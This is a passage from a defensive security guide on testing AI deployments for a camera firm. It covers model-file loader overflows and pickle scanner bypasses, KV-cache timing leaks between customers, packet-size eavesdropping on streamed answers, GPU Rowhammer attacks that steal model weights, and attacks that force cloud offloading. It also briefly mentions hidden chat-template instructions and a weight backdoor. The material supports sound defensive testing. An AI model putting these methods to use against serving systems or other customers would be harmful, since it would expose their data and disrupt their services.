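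Five of the ten flaws, including both in llama-server, were still unpatched when the researchers checked on 1 June 2026. They say the maintainers closed several of their reports without a fix, but they don't give the maintainers' reasons. They also published their own patches, which an organisation would have to reapply and retest with each new release.

A version check would find no safe release to install in such a case. But attackers can reach the llama-server flaws only if the idle option is on, so the firm can protect itself by keeping it off. The team should check the settings of the running server, because a start-up script may contain an option nobody remembers adding.

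### How a model file can attack a server

A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Some call functions, which may do something harmless, such as creating a table of numbers, or dangerous, such as starting another program. Any hostile code runs while the file is loading, before anyone queries the model.

Other formats contain only data, though they can still cause trouble:

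| What the server loads | What it contains | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, common in older PyTorch models | Instructions for rebuilding objects | Runs code by design |
| Safetensors | A description of each table of weights, then the numbers | Only through a flaw in the software that reads it |
| GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses | Weights, settings, the tokenizer and a chat template | Through a flaw in the reader, or through the template |
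| A model folder with its own Python files | Weights and program code | Runs the code if the loader's settings allow it |

A chat template arranges a conversation into the prompt that the model receives. Whoever writes the template can add instructions that users never see, and the attack that Cross describes used this to make its instructions persist. Templates are also small programs, so the runtime has to restrict what they can do. In 2024, researchers found that a popular Python package for llama.cpp did not restrict them, so a template could run code on the machine.

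Flaws in model file loaders often involve sizes. A model file lists the dimensions of each table, and the loader uses them to calculate how much memory to reserve. Suppose a loader stores sizes in a single byte, which can hold values up to 255. A table of 20 by 20 one-byte numbers needs 400 bytes, but the calculation wraps around after 255, so the loader reserves only 144. If it then reads all 400 bytes, it writes the last 256 over whatever comes next in memory. Real loaders use much larger size fields, but an attacker can choose dimensions large enough to overflow those too.

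llama.cpp has had this problem repeatedly. Willison, in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, covered a group of flaws that its developers patched in January 2024. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records another size overflow in July 2025, and *llama.cpp — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, a list of the library's published flaws, includes one from March 2026 that got around the 2025 fix. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-27940*, the newer flaw let a file write at least 528 bytes beyond the reserved memory.

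To test the office server, the team makes a harmless pickle file that creates an empty marker file when a program loads it. The team tries to load the pickle file through every route that accepts models, such as an upload page, a shared folder or a download command. The server passes if it rejects the pickle file and the marker never appears. The team then tries to make the server fetch a model from an outside address that isn't on the firm's approved list. The server should block this too.

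### Fuzzing a model loader

Fuzzing means giving a program a very large number of damaged inputs and watching for failures. It suits model loaders because a single wrong number in a file can cause a serious error. The work has five steps:

1. Build a small program that loads one model file and then stops. Compile it with a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it touches memory outside a reserved area or memory it has already released.
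2. Collect seed files, which are valid models for the fuzzer to alter. They should be tiny, because a file of several gigabytes would make each attempt slow, and they should use different features of the format.
3. Mutate the seeds by flipping bits, removing sections and replacing sizes with extreme values.
4. Record which parts of the loader's code each altered file reaches. If a file reaches new code, keep it as another seed.
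5. Save every file that causes a crash, a hang or excessive memory use. Reduce it to the smallest version that still fails, and group failures that have the same cause.

Coverage feedback, the recording in step 4, makes the search much faster. GGUF files begin with the four letters "GGUF", and a fuzzer guessing four random bytes would be right about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the loader checks one letter at a time, a correct first letter makes the program run new code. The fuzzer keeps that file and works on the next letter, so it needs at most 256 tries per letter, or 1,024 in all. Valid seeds already contain these letters, but the same method helps the fuzzer pass checks on later parts of the file.

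A memory-error detector matters because a program can read a few bytes too many and keep running normally. Tokarev and Itach used one such detector, AddressSanitizer, to confirm that one part of llama-server had released memory that another part was still using.

A repeatable crash proves that somebody who can supply a file can stop the loader, but not that they can steal data or run code. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) describes a file that makes llama.cpp fail an assertion, a check that deliberately stops the program when something is wrong. The record's severity score counts a serious loss of confidentiality and no loss of availability, the reverse of what such a stop would normally cause. The team should work out the effect of a crash for itself instead of relying on the score.

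An out-of-bounds write is more serious, especially if the file controls what the program writes and where. The team should fix it without waiting for proof of code execution, since building a working attack could take far longer than adding a size check.

A fuzzing run without crashes is evidence only about the code that the files reached. At 500 files a second, a fuzzer tries about 43 million files a day, but they may all reach only the same third of the loader, so the test report should give the share of the loader's code that was reached. Fuzzing one file at a time would also have missed the idle flaw in llama-server, which depends on two things happening at once. Tokarev and Itach found it by reading the code and drawing the possible order of events.

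The firm should fuzz the loader on the shops' recorders if its own engineers wrote or changed it, or if customers can supply their own detectors. It doesn't need to fuzz every program it installs. For the office server, accepting models only from a few known sources and keeping the software up to date makes more sense than fuzzing.

### What model scanners catch

A model scanner checks a file for signs of hostile code before anyone loads it. For a pickle file, it reads the instructions without running them and compares the functions they call with a list of dangerous ones. This catches crude attacks, such as a file that directly calls the function for running system commands. But the list is always incomplete, because Python has many ways to do the same thing.

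The scanner and the loader may also read a file differently. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face, a large public library of models, whose scanning tool had not flagged them as unsafe. The files used an unusual form of compression, and the pickle inside was broken partway through. The loader runs a pickle's instructions in order, so the malicious code ran before the loader reached the error. Later that year, JFrog published three ways to bypass PickleScan, a common scanner, one of which needed only a misleading file extension.

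The firm can test its scanner with variants of the harmless marker file, such as a different extension, a damaged ending or an unusual archive. If the scanner passes a file that creates the marker when loaded, the scanner has a gap. The firm should also check that the server refuses any file that causes a scanner error, since a file the scanner couldn't read hasn't passed.

Even a perfect scanner for hostile code would miss a backdoor in the weights, such as the one in the rounding example, because the backdoor consists of ordinary-looking numbers rather than code. A scan also can't show that a chat template gives the model honest instructions, so somebody should read the template.

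Refusing pickle files is therefore better than relying on a scanner to identify the malicious ones. If the firm needs a model that exists only as a pickle, an engineer can convert it to safetensors on a disposable machine without network access or passwords, then copy over only the converted file.

### Testing limits on memory and requests

A language model's KV cache stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the same text again, and it grows with the length of the conversation. If the cache takes 128 KB per token and the server accepts conversations of 32,000 tokens, each full conversation needs about 4.1 GB. A 24 GB GPU with 5 GB of weights can then hold only four full conversations at once, so five employees with long documents could exceed its memory without meaning to.

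The team sends increasingly long prompts to a copy of the server, first one at a time and then several at once. It also tries oversized images, requests that stay open without finishing, and model downloads larger than the free disk space. Throughout the test, the team uses another account to send a short question every few seconds. The server passes if it refuses or queues the excess, keeps answering the short questions within an agreed time, and returns to its normal memory use afterwards.

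The limits have to cover model files and supporting services too. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), the mailing list post from May, includes GGUF files that exhaust the loader's memory. About a quarter of the exposed servers running the GPU monitoring service mentioned earlier also offered debugging pages that let callers hold a request open for as long as they chose. Enough of these requests could exhaust the service's memory and crash it. The researchers first blamed careless administrators, but then got the same result with Nvidia's unmodified official package.

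A separate memory limit for each service would keep such a crash from slowing the model. The team can check this by making the monitoring service use up its memory and timing the model's answers while that service restarts.

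## Testing the separation between customers of a shared cloud service

The camera firm can check every setting on its office server, but it can inspect very little on the cloud provider's machines, which run its model and serve other customers at the same time. It can still test some of the barriers between it and those customers, using only its own accounts and machines.

Another customer might learn about the firm's prompts from how quickly the service answers, because the service may reuse work it has already done on them. Somebody watching the network might guess the subject of an encrypted answer from the sizes of its packets. A program on the same GPU might read or change the firm's data by disturbing the memory chips. The tests below don't show whether the provider's administrators can read the data.

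### How one prompt can speed up another

A language model must process the whole prompt before it begins its answer, and many services keep the resulting KV cache for a while. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the service reuses the stored results for that part and computes only the rest. This technique, called prefix caching, saves a lot of computation when thousands of prompts begin with the same instructions.

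Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed a small open model on an Nvidia A100 GPU with prompts that shared 2,119 tokens. The first token of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds to arrive without the cache and 32.8 with it. A customer who guesses at another customer's prompt and gets an unusually fast answer may therefore have learned that someone else recently sent the same text.

Serving programs such as vLLM divide a prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and store each block's results under a key:

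*h*₀ = *H*(tokens of block 0)

*h*ⱼ = *H*(*h*ⱼ₋₁, tokens of block *j*)

*H* is a hash function, which turns its input into a short code that is practically unique to that input. Each key includes the one before it, so a block matches only if everything before it matches too. If two prompts share their first 100 tokens, the service can reuse six full blocks (96 tokens) and has to process the other four tokens again. If they first differ at token 20, it can reuse only one block.

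The keys don't identify the customer, so a prompt from one account can match blocks from another unless the provider adds something to the keys that distinguishes accounts.

Reading an unknown prompt this way is hard because the attacker has to guess a whole block before anything matches. Addagada puts the number of possible 16-token blocks at about 10⁸³. But many applications build prompts from templates. If only an eight-digit account number is unknown, there are 100 million possibilities, and checking a particular number takes a single request. Larger blocks don't prevent this, since the attacker already knows the rest of the text.

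### Timing a prompt from two accounts

To test the provider, the firm opens two accounts, A and B, in separate organisations. It sends a long random text from A, then the same text from B, and records the time until B receives the first token. For comparison, B also sends random texts of the same length that A never sent. The firm needs a new text for every timing, because B's own request puts the text in the cache. It sends the two kinds of request from B in random order, as in the leakage test on the camera's chip.

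If a cache hit saves *d* milliseconds and the timings have a standard deviation of σ, the number of timings needed for each kind of request is about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 1.645)² σ² / *d*².

The constants give the test a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a leak of that size. If a hit saves 40 milliseconds and the standard deviation is also 40 milliseconds, about 26 timings of each kind are enough. With a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, the team needs about 650, because five times the noise requires 25 times as many timings.

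The team also needs a positive control, in which B sends the same text twice. If the second answer is no faster, either the service didn't cache the text or the test can't detect caching, so a pass between A and B doesn't show that their caches are separate. This control also gives the team a value for *d*. Some services report how many cached tokens they used for each request. If that number is above zero the first time B sends one of A's texts, the accounts share a cache and the team can skip the timing.

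In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the difference grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and shrank on faster GPUs and under heavy traffic. The team should therefore test with long texts at a quiet time of day. Pennas and colleagues also note that OpenAI caches only prompts above 1,024 tokens, so a test with shorter prompts would find nothing there even if every customer shared one cache.

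A service may also spread requests over several machines with separate caches. With four machines and random routing, B's requests would reach the machine with A's text a quarter of the time. The average time saved would fall from 40 milliseconds to 10, and the team would need more than 400 timings of each kind instead of 26.

Providers publish rules about who shares a cache. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation, Anthropic by workspace, Azure OpenAI by subscription and Amazon Bedrock by account. vLLM doesn't separate them by default. After the timing leak received the identifier CVE-2025-46570, vLLM added an optional salt, an extra value that goes into the first key. The two-account test checks whether a provider's rule holds on the day of the test.

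### Households that share one account

All of the camera firm's customers reach the cloud model through the firm's single account, so the provider can't tell one household from another. Even if a test found perfect separation between accounts A and B, it would not show that the households are separated from each other. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) raises the same problem for resellers and applications that serve many people through one account.

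Suppose the firm's software builds each prompt from fixed instructions, then the customer's question, then descriptions of that household's clips. If two households ask the same question, their prompts are identical up to the end of the question. If the identical part is long enough for the service to cache, one household could check whether another had recently asked a particular question. The firm can test this with two households of its own, using the phone app as a customer would. The app adds its own delays, so the team will probably need many more timings than it did with direct access.

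The firm can fix this without the provider's help by adding a long secret random string for each household right after the fixed instructions. Because the keys are chained, every later block has a different key for each household, while the instructions before the string stay shared. If the provider accepts a salt with each request, the firm can use that instead, but a salt in the first key would stop households from sharing the instructions.

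Addagada proposes a similar design, with the salt added where the private text begins. If 2,000 of 2,119 tokens are shared instructions, it would save an estimated 93% as much time as full sharing. With 1,500 shared tokens, it would save only 63% as much. These figures are extrapolations from the two timings above, since Addagada tested the defence only in simulation. Even with this defence, anyone who knows the shared instructions can check whether somebody has used them recently.

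### Separate caches or selective sharing

Giving each customer a separate cache is the simplest protection. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran three published attacks against three models. On the largest model, the attacks recovered 59% to 92% of their targets without a defence. With separate caches, no attack recovered more than 1% on any model.

Separate caches prevent customers from reusing each other's cached computation. On the largest model, this made the median wait for the first token 44% to 46% longer. The test used public prompts from 500 simulated users. The slowdown would be smaller on a service whose customers have little text in common. Pennas and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 30% of requests shared a prefix with another user's.

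Pennas and colleagues built CacheSolidarity, which lets customers share cached text until sharing looks risky. The system records which customer created each cache entry. When a second customer reuses an entry, the system flags it, and from then on customers can reuse what follows it only if they created that part themselves. This blocks an attacker who keeps changing the last part of a guess. Compared with separate caches, the system achieved up to 70% more reuse and up to 30% lower latency.

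Pennas and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't protect text in the first block or stop an attacker whose first guess is right. They estimate that a first guess would succeed for about 3% of the prompts in four public datasets. An attacker who already has a particular name or document in mind could do much better.

Sun and Xiao tested the system and found that the flags leak information too. A flag's position shows where two customers' prompts diverged and changes how much of a later prompt the service can reuse. A provider that adds bookkeeping to its cache should test whether customers can detect the bookkeeping.

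### Can a service hide a cache hit?

Another approach keeps the shared cache but delays fast answers so they look slow. Two papers from November 2026 disagree about how well this can work.

Yan and Zhang argue that a service needs to delay answers only when somebody seems to be guessing. To recover a long secret, an attacker has to try many different continuations of the same text, which ordinary customers rarely do. Their system, Mirage, counts these continuations, answers the first at full speed, and delays later answers to match the time an uncached answer would take. In their tests, the three attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. An ordinary first request took about 150 milliseconds, while requests during an attack took 418. The GPU processes other customers' requests during the delay.

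Sun and Xiao argue that an attacker can detect a cache hit because it shortens the wait for the requests queued behind it, some of which can be the attacker's own.

Suppose a GPU processes 2,000 tokens in each step. The attacker sends a guess with 1,000 tokens that may be in the cache and 500 new ones, followed by an unrelated request of 1,500 tokens. If the guess is right, the GPU processes only 500 + 1,500 = 2,000 tokens, and both requests finish in one step. If it is wrong, the GPU has to process 3,000 tokens, and the second request has to wait for another step. The attacker can therefore check the guess by timing only the second request, which contains none of the victim's text.

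Sun and Xiao score a test by its chance of returning "cached" when the text is cached, minus its chance of returning "cached" when it isn't. Answering at random scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. They replayed real traffic on one machine running vLLM at up to half its capacity, and a test using a single guess scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. A test based on the guess's own response time scored no more than 0.19 for a text of 1,024 tokens.

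The two-account test could therefore miss a leak in a busy service. In one of these runs, the typical time saved on the guess itself was 1 to 16 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 43 to 91 milliseconds. By the formula above, the firm would need about 190 timings of each kind in the best case and more than 200,000 in the worst.

Random delays don't solve the problem unless they are very long. Addagada's design can add noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, which stopped a simulated attack. Sun and Xiao's method still scored at least 0.98 with that noise added to their recordings. Lowering the score to 0.1 on an idle machine took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer. Sun and Xiao also prove that, under stated conditions, any speed-up that customers can notice from each other's text also leaks information, so only the provider can benefit from sharing that leaks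 nothing.

Sun and Xiao don't list Mirage among the defences they examined, but their argument seems to apply to it, because Mirage delays the suspicious answer without delaying the unrelated requests behind it. Mirage also allows one guess at full speed, and Sun and Xiao need only one. A single guess can't reveal a long random secret, as Yan and Zhang point out, but it can confirm that somebody is using a known document.

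Sun and Xiao did not test the new attack on any commercial service, and with four machines their score for texts of 1,024 tokens fell to between 0.60 and 0.71. A positive answer can also be unreliable if the attacker tries many unlikely texts. When only one text in 1,000 is cached, a positive answer could be right as little as 14% of the time at their error rates.

| Fix | What an attacker may still learn | Reported cost |
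|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each customer | Nothing about other customers' prompts from cache timing, but people behind one account stay unseparated | 44% to 46% longer median wait in one test |
| Separate cache after the shared instructions | Whether somebody is using those instructions | An estimated 7% of the saving with 2,000 shared tokens, 37% with 1,500 |
| Selective sharing | Whether a first guess is right, and where flags are | Less than separate caches |
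| Delays only when somebody seems to be guessing | Whether a first guess is right, and probably more from the requests behind it | About 270 milliseconds during an attack, almost nothing otherwise |
| Random delays on every answer | Most cache hits, unless the delays are long | 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer |

The firm should cache each household's private text separately, because the harm would come from someone confirming a guess about a household. The fixed instructions can stay in a shared cache if they contain nothing secret.

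### What an eavesdropper can learn from a streamed answer

Encryption hides the words of an answer but not the size or timing of the packets that carry it. Chat services usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as the model produces it, so a longer word makes a slightly longer packet. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network, can record the packets' sizes and timing without an account at the service. This eavesdropper has none of the six access levels, so the firm should add the network connection to its map as a separate entry.

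In November 2025, Microsoft researchers published Whisper Leak, a study of how much the sizes and timing of encrypted packets reveal about conversations with language models. They recorded encrypted answers from 28 models and trained classifiers to use only this information to distinguish conversations about the legality of money laundering from unrelated ones. For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations they found with the share of their alarms that were correct.

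The study also simulated an eavesdropper looking for one such conversation among 10,000. For many models, every conversation the classifiers flagged was a target, although they found only 5% to 20% of the targets. This might be enough for a government that wants to identify a few people with confidence.

When the target subject is rare, it is hard to show that a classifier's false alarm rate is low enough. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 10,000 unrelated conversations could still have a true false alarm rate of about 0.03%. If 100 of a million conversations are on the target subject and the classifier finds 10% of those, it would raise 10 correct alarms and, at that rate, about 300 false ones.

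Microsoft told the affected providers about the problem before publishing. OpenAI added a field of random text of varying length to its streamed messages, and Microsoft did the same on Azure. Mistral made a similar change, and xAI also introduced a protection. Microsoft said the Azure change reduced the attack to a level it no longer considered a practical risk, but Microsoft was judging its own service. The study found that random padding, sending tokens in groups and adding fake packets all weakened the attack without fully preventing it.

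Random padding may not be enough to hide the length of an answer. Suppose a service adds 0 to 31 random bytes to each message, so the padding has a standard deviation of about 9 bytes. Over an answer of 400 messages, the standard deviation of the total padding is only about 185 bytes, because the large and small additions partly cancel out. Two answers whose lengths differ by 2,000 bytes would still be easy to tell apart, and padding doesn't change the timing of the messages.

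To test the firm's own service, its staff ask the cloud model 500 questions about whether anyone was at home and 500 about other subjects, in random order. A computer on the same network records the packet sizes and times. They train a classifier on 800 of the conversations and test it on the other 200. All rewordings of a question should go in the same set, either training or test, or the classifier could succeed by recognising questions from its training.

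If the 200 conversations are evenly divided between the two subjects, guessing would usually give an accuracy between 43% and 57%. A clearly higher result shows a leak. As a check, the team repeats the process with the labels shuffled, which should give an accuracy of about 50%. A result near 50% with the real labels shows only that this classifier failed, so the team should try more than one.

The answers travel from the provider to the firm's server and then to the customer's phone, and the team should record both connections. The firm controls the second connection, and since the answers are short, its server can wait until each one is complete and pad it to a multiple of 1,024 bytes. Answers of 300 and 900 bytes would then both be 1,024 bytes. Longer answers will still take longer to arrive, so the firm should repeat the test after this change.

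### Rowhammer on GPUs

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a row of bits. The charge leaks, so it has to be refreshed regularly. In GDDR6, the memory used in many workstation GPUs, the machine refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds. A Rowhammer attack accesses chosen rows so often between refreshes that neighbouring rows lose charge faster and some of their bits flip. The attacker's program never accesses the rows it damages, so ordinary permission checks don't stop it.

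In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used an attack called GPUHammer to flip bits in a machine learning model's weights on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud providers also rent out. This made the model less accurate. They found only about 16 flips per gigabyte.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used a few bit flips to change one entry in the GPU's page tables, which let an ordinary program read and write all of the GPU's memory. On a card that several programs took turns using, the researchers stole cryptographic keys and language model weights. They also altered a maths library, which reduced the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to zero. They then took control of the host computer, even though an IOMMU limited the GPU's access to the host's memory.

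In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then produced far more bit flips. The table compares the three attacks. ECC is error-correcting memory, which can repair some flipped bits.

| Attack | Card | ECC during the test | Flips per gigabyte with ECC off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | Off | 16 | A less accurate model |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | Off | 45 | Control of the GPU's memory and the host |
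| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Off on all four, then on for the A6000 | About 73,000 to 378,000 | Crashes and control of the host with ECC on |

### How far error correction helps

On these cards, ECC appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one flipped bit in such a group. It can detect two flips but not repair them, and three may make it "correct" the data to a wrong value without warning.

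Nvidia recommends turning ECC on to defend against Rowhammer, and ECC stopped the attacks known before GPUThor. But it makes a card up to 10% slower and uses about 6% of its memory. In the GPUBreach study, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered A6000 and A4000 machines with ECC off by default. The cloud provider that supplied the A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards for the GPUThor study gave customers no way to turn ECC on.

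GPUThor produced so many bit flips that some fell in the same group. With ECC off, the researchers found 387 groups with two flipped bits and two with three. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one error an hour that it couldn't repair. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset the GPU. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker could use these errors to keep a cloud machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

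They also took control of the host with ECC on. The triple-flip version worked even with an IOMMU on, but the double-flip version needed it off. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final stage took under two minutes. They assumed that one customer had the machine to themselves, so these attacks don't show that one cloud customer can take over another's data while ECC is on. The crashes are more directly relevant to shared machines, because an error that stops every program also stops other customers' programs.

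Anyone who runs GPUs for several customers should still turn ECC on, but should not treat it as a complete defence. The tests on the four cards with ECC off produced roughly 189,000 flips, and fewer than one in 200 were in a group that ECC couldn't repair. With ECC on, an attacker needs much more time and is likely to cause crashes along the way.

The A6000 results don't cover server GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which use a different kind of memory called HBM. Lin and colleagues produced no bit flips on the HBM cards they tried, but this is only weak evidence that HBM is safe, because they had built the attack for other chips. A security notice from Nvidia also suggests that several generations of its GPUs may be affected. Newer server cards can limit a crash to the program that caused it, but their ECC has the same weakness against triple flips.

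### Checking a GPU without attacking it

If the firm rents a GPU directly, it can read the card's model and ECC setting with Nvidia's management tool. It should not run a Rowhammer test on a rented card, because the test could crash other customers' programs. Each error that ECC can't repair also permanently retires a row of memory. After the ninth such error in one section of memory, the card reports that it qualifies for replacement.

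A firm that owns a spare card of the same model can run published test code on it. If the card averages one unrepairable error an hour, a three-hour test has a 5% chance of producing none, while a 30-minute test has a 61% chance. Cards differ, so a clean result on one is weak evidence about the rest. Most customers will benefit more from checking the settings.

Administrators can also watch the number of errors that ECC repairs, since a sudden rise may indicate an attack. Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The retirement of damaged rows is another warning sign, but it doesn't appear after a triple flip.

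The firm's map also includes data left behind on a shared GPU, which is easier to test safely. The firm runs two programs on its own machine. The first fills the GPU's memory with a known pattern and exits. The second, running under a different user account, then requests memory and searches it for the pattern before writing anything. The test should cover the small memories inside the GPU's cores as well as the main memory, and use the same driver and sharing method as the cloud service. The firm will have to ask the provider which driver and sharing method it uses.

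### What to ask the provider

| | What the firm can test | What only the provider can test | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache | Whether one of its accounts, or one test household, speeds up another | Whether a hit speeds up other requests under real traffic | The exact boundary between caches, how long entries last, and results that include later requests |
| Streamed answers | Whether packet sizes and timing reveal the subject of its own conversations | Whether the protection works for every model and type of connection | The kind of padding, the date it began, and test results with and without it |
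| GPU memory | Model, driver and ECC setting on a card it rents directly | Resistance to Rowhammer on the cards in use, and whether memory is clear before the next customer | Card models, ECC and IOMMU settings, how customers share a card, and who watches the error counts |

The firm uses its cloud model through an ordinary account and can't see which GPU processes a request, so for that row of the table it depends almost entirely on the provider's evidence. A general promise that customers are "isolated" isn't enough, because the provider may mean separate accounts on one GPU, separate sections of a GPU or separate machines. The provider should state which arrangement it uses and whether it will tell customers before changing it.

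Renting a whole machine would remove other customers from the GPU, but it could cost much more, and it would not separate the firm's households from one another or change what an eavesdropper can see. The firm should start by running the household test and padding answers, since it can fix both problems itself, and ask for the GPU evidence in the meantime.

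## Testing the hand-over between device and cloud

The camera firm's detector runs entirely on the cameras, and its cloud model only answers questions about stored footage. Suppose the firm adds a larger detector in the cloud. Each camera would still handle easy pictures itself, but would send a picture to the cloud when its detector's confidence is low.

The firm must then decide what a camera sends, which rule triggers sending, which machine receives the data, and what the camera does when the connection fails. Any of these decisions can be wrong even if both detectors work well, so they need their own tests.

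### Testing the routing rule

One common rule is a confidence gate, which compares the probabilities of the model's two most likely answers. If the threshold is 0.72 and the detector gives "person" 0.90 and "dog" 0.06, the gap is 0.84, so the camera answers by itself. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.40, the gap is only 0.15, so the camera sends the picture to the cloud.

Suppose the 200,000 cameras handle a million requests a day and send 2% of them, or 20,000, to the cloud. If that share rises to 30%, the cloud receives 300,000 requests, 15 times as many. The total is still a million, so a monitor that counts only total requests would miss the change.

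Waiting times can grow much faster than the load. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is

*W* = ρ / (μ(1 − ρ)),

where μ is the number of requests the machine can process per second and ρ is the share of the time it is busy. If the machine processes four pictures a second and the load is steady all day, 20,000 pictures keep it busy 6% of the time and the average wait is 15 milliseconds. With 300,000, it is busy 87% of the time and the average wait is 1.6 seconds, more than 100 times as long.

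To do this, an attacker would have to control what about 57,000 cameras see. That is about 29% of all requests, assuming the attacker's pictures always go to the cloud and everyone else's still go 2% of the time. But snow on thousands of lenses or a faulty update to the small detector could have the same effect without an attacker.

The team replays four sets of pictures on a shipped camera: ordinary ones, hard ones taken at night or in bad weather, ones with random noise, and ones altered to lower the detector's confidence. For each set, it records the share sent to the cloud. It also counts the pictures on which the small detector is confident but wrong, because the larger detector never sees them and a burglar would want to cause such errors.

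### The GateDrain attack

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacks a confidence gate between a small image model on a Jetson Orin Nano and a larger one on an Nvidia A100. The small model took 1.30 milliseconds per picture and the large one took 27.4. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 8, the same bound as in the detector tests.

| What the attacker has | Sent to the cloud before | Sent to the cloud after |
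|---|---|---|
| Full access to the small model and the gate | 46.3% | 99.9% |
| A similar model to practise on | 46.3% | 69.4% |
| Only the routing decision, with up to 31 tries per picture | 46.3% | 88.5% |
| One fixed pattern for all pictures | 45.85% | 78.75% |

An attacker with full access could send almost every picture to the cloud by changing the colour values by 1. Random noise had to change them by 16 to send 91%. The attacker in the third row might learn the routing decision from the response time, since cloud answers take much longer, but Gu and colleagues didn't try this over a real network.

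They then simulated 50 requests a second, with a cloud model that could process about 36.5. Normally, 46% of the requests, or 23 a second, reached the cloud. When an attacker controlled half of the requests and sent all of those to the cloud, the cloud received 36.5 requests a second (46% of the 25 honest ones plus all 25 of the attacker's), which is about its capacity. The 99th-percentile response time for honest users' cloud requests rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds.

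This tenfold slowdown depends on the set-up, and with other arrival patterns it ranged from 2.3 to 12.8 times. The simulation left out network delays, and the pictures were digital files that never passed through a camera. The study is therefore good evidence that an attacker can control a confidence gate, but weak evidence of how long a real service's users would wait. But 46% of the pictures went to the cloud even without an attack, so the attack could at most roughly double the cloud's work. If only 2% normally went to the cloud, as at the camera firm, an attack could multiply that work by up to 50.

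The large model also can't be relied on to correct the damage. Its accuracy on the pictures the attack sent to it fell from 90.6% before alteration to 82.4% after, even though the attack targeted only the small model.

A provider can limit how many requests each sender may pass to the cloud. In the simulation, this limit worked fairly well against 25 hostile senders, with 99% of logged-in users' requests finishing within 252 milliseconds. When the attacker spread the same load over 250 senders, that time rose to 1,730 milliseconds. Combining the limits with priority for logged-in users and an overall cap on everyone else cut it to 72 milliseconds. But the cap turned away 52.1% of the cloud requests from honest users who weren't logged in, leaving them with the small model's answer for those requests.

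The camera firm can identify each camera by its key, but it would still need a cap on the total number of pictures. Even a limit of three pictures a day per camera would let 200,000 cameras send 600,000 a day, and the machine in the example can process only 345,600. As with the copying campaigns, the team should test the limits with many low-volume senders as well as one high-volume sender.

### When the link fails

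In their survey of attacks on speed, Gu and colleagues list the fallback policy among the factors that determine whether a slow model makes the whole system fail. The testing team checks this policy by cutting a camera's connection before, during and after an upload, and by making the server answer very slowly. The camera should send the small detector's alert on time, marked as unconfirmed.

A camera should also wait before retrying a failed request. If every camera immediately retries three times, 300,000 requests can become 1.2 million when the cloud is already overloaded.

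An attacker may jam a household's Wi-Fi so that the camera has to rely on its small detector alone. The firm therefore can't count on the larger detector in the cloud to catch a burglar with a printed patch. The team should repeat its patch tests with the link down and check that the camera stores its alerts until the connection returns.

### Data that should stay on the device

The phone app could also use the cloud as a fallback, for instance when a busy day produces too much for the summariser to handle. If the firm promised that transcripts of what visitors say would stay on the phone, it would break that promise immediately unless it changed its diagnostic logs, which already contain transcripts.

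To look for other leaks, the team plants an unusual phrase, as in the prompt injection tests, this time by speaking it at the door of a test household. It then triggers every kind of fallback it can by giving the summariser too much text, using up the phone's memory, crashing the model and interrupting an upload. A test version of the app records each request just before encryption. The team searches for the phrase in these requests, the crash reports, the files waiting for another upload attempt and the server's logs.

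The team should check crash reports especially carefully, because developers may attach the whole input to help them reproduce a fault. The team should also look for summaries that reword the phrase, which a simple search would miss. As a control, the team must confirm that the search finds the phrase on the phone.

Pictures need a similar test. If a camera is supposed to send only the area around a doubtful object, the tester puts a printed code at the edge of the view. The code shouldn't appear in anything that reaches the cloud.

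### How attestation works

Encryption protects a picture on its way to the cloud, but the server has to decrypt it before the detector can use it. Confidential computing protects data during use as well. As RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains, this protection often relies on trusted execution environments with encrypted memory. Attestation lets a camera or phone check that it is dealing with such an environment before it sends anything:

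1. **Measure the software.** As the protected machine starts, it computes a hash of each component before running it and combines the hashes into one measurement: *m*ⱼ = *H*(*m*ⱼ₋₁, component *j*). Changing any component changes the final value.
2. **Sign the measurement.** The chip signs it with a private key that the chip's maker has certified. The signed statement also includes a random number chosen by the device that is checking, and a public key that the protected software has just created.
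3. **Compare it with an expected value.** The device checks the signature, the random number and the software version, and looks up the measurement in a list of approved ones.
4. **Release the secret.** If everything matches, the device encrypts its data with the public key from the statement. Only the protected software has the matching private key.

The random number shows that the statement is new. The public key stops another machine from passing on a genuine statement and receiving the data itself.

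A matching measurement shows only that the machine runs the expected software, which may still have bugs or write the data to a log. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists both among the problems that confidential computing doesn't solve, along with side channels and physical attacks. The operator can still switch the machine off.

### Personal data going up, weights going down

Apple and Google use attestation to protect personal data that leaves a phone. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the device's own model. According to Apple, a phone encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly listed software can read it, and the servers delete the data after answering. Apple also publishes the software, so outside researchers can examine the software that an approved measurement identifies.

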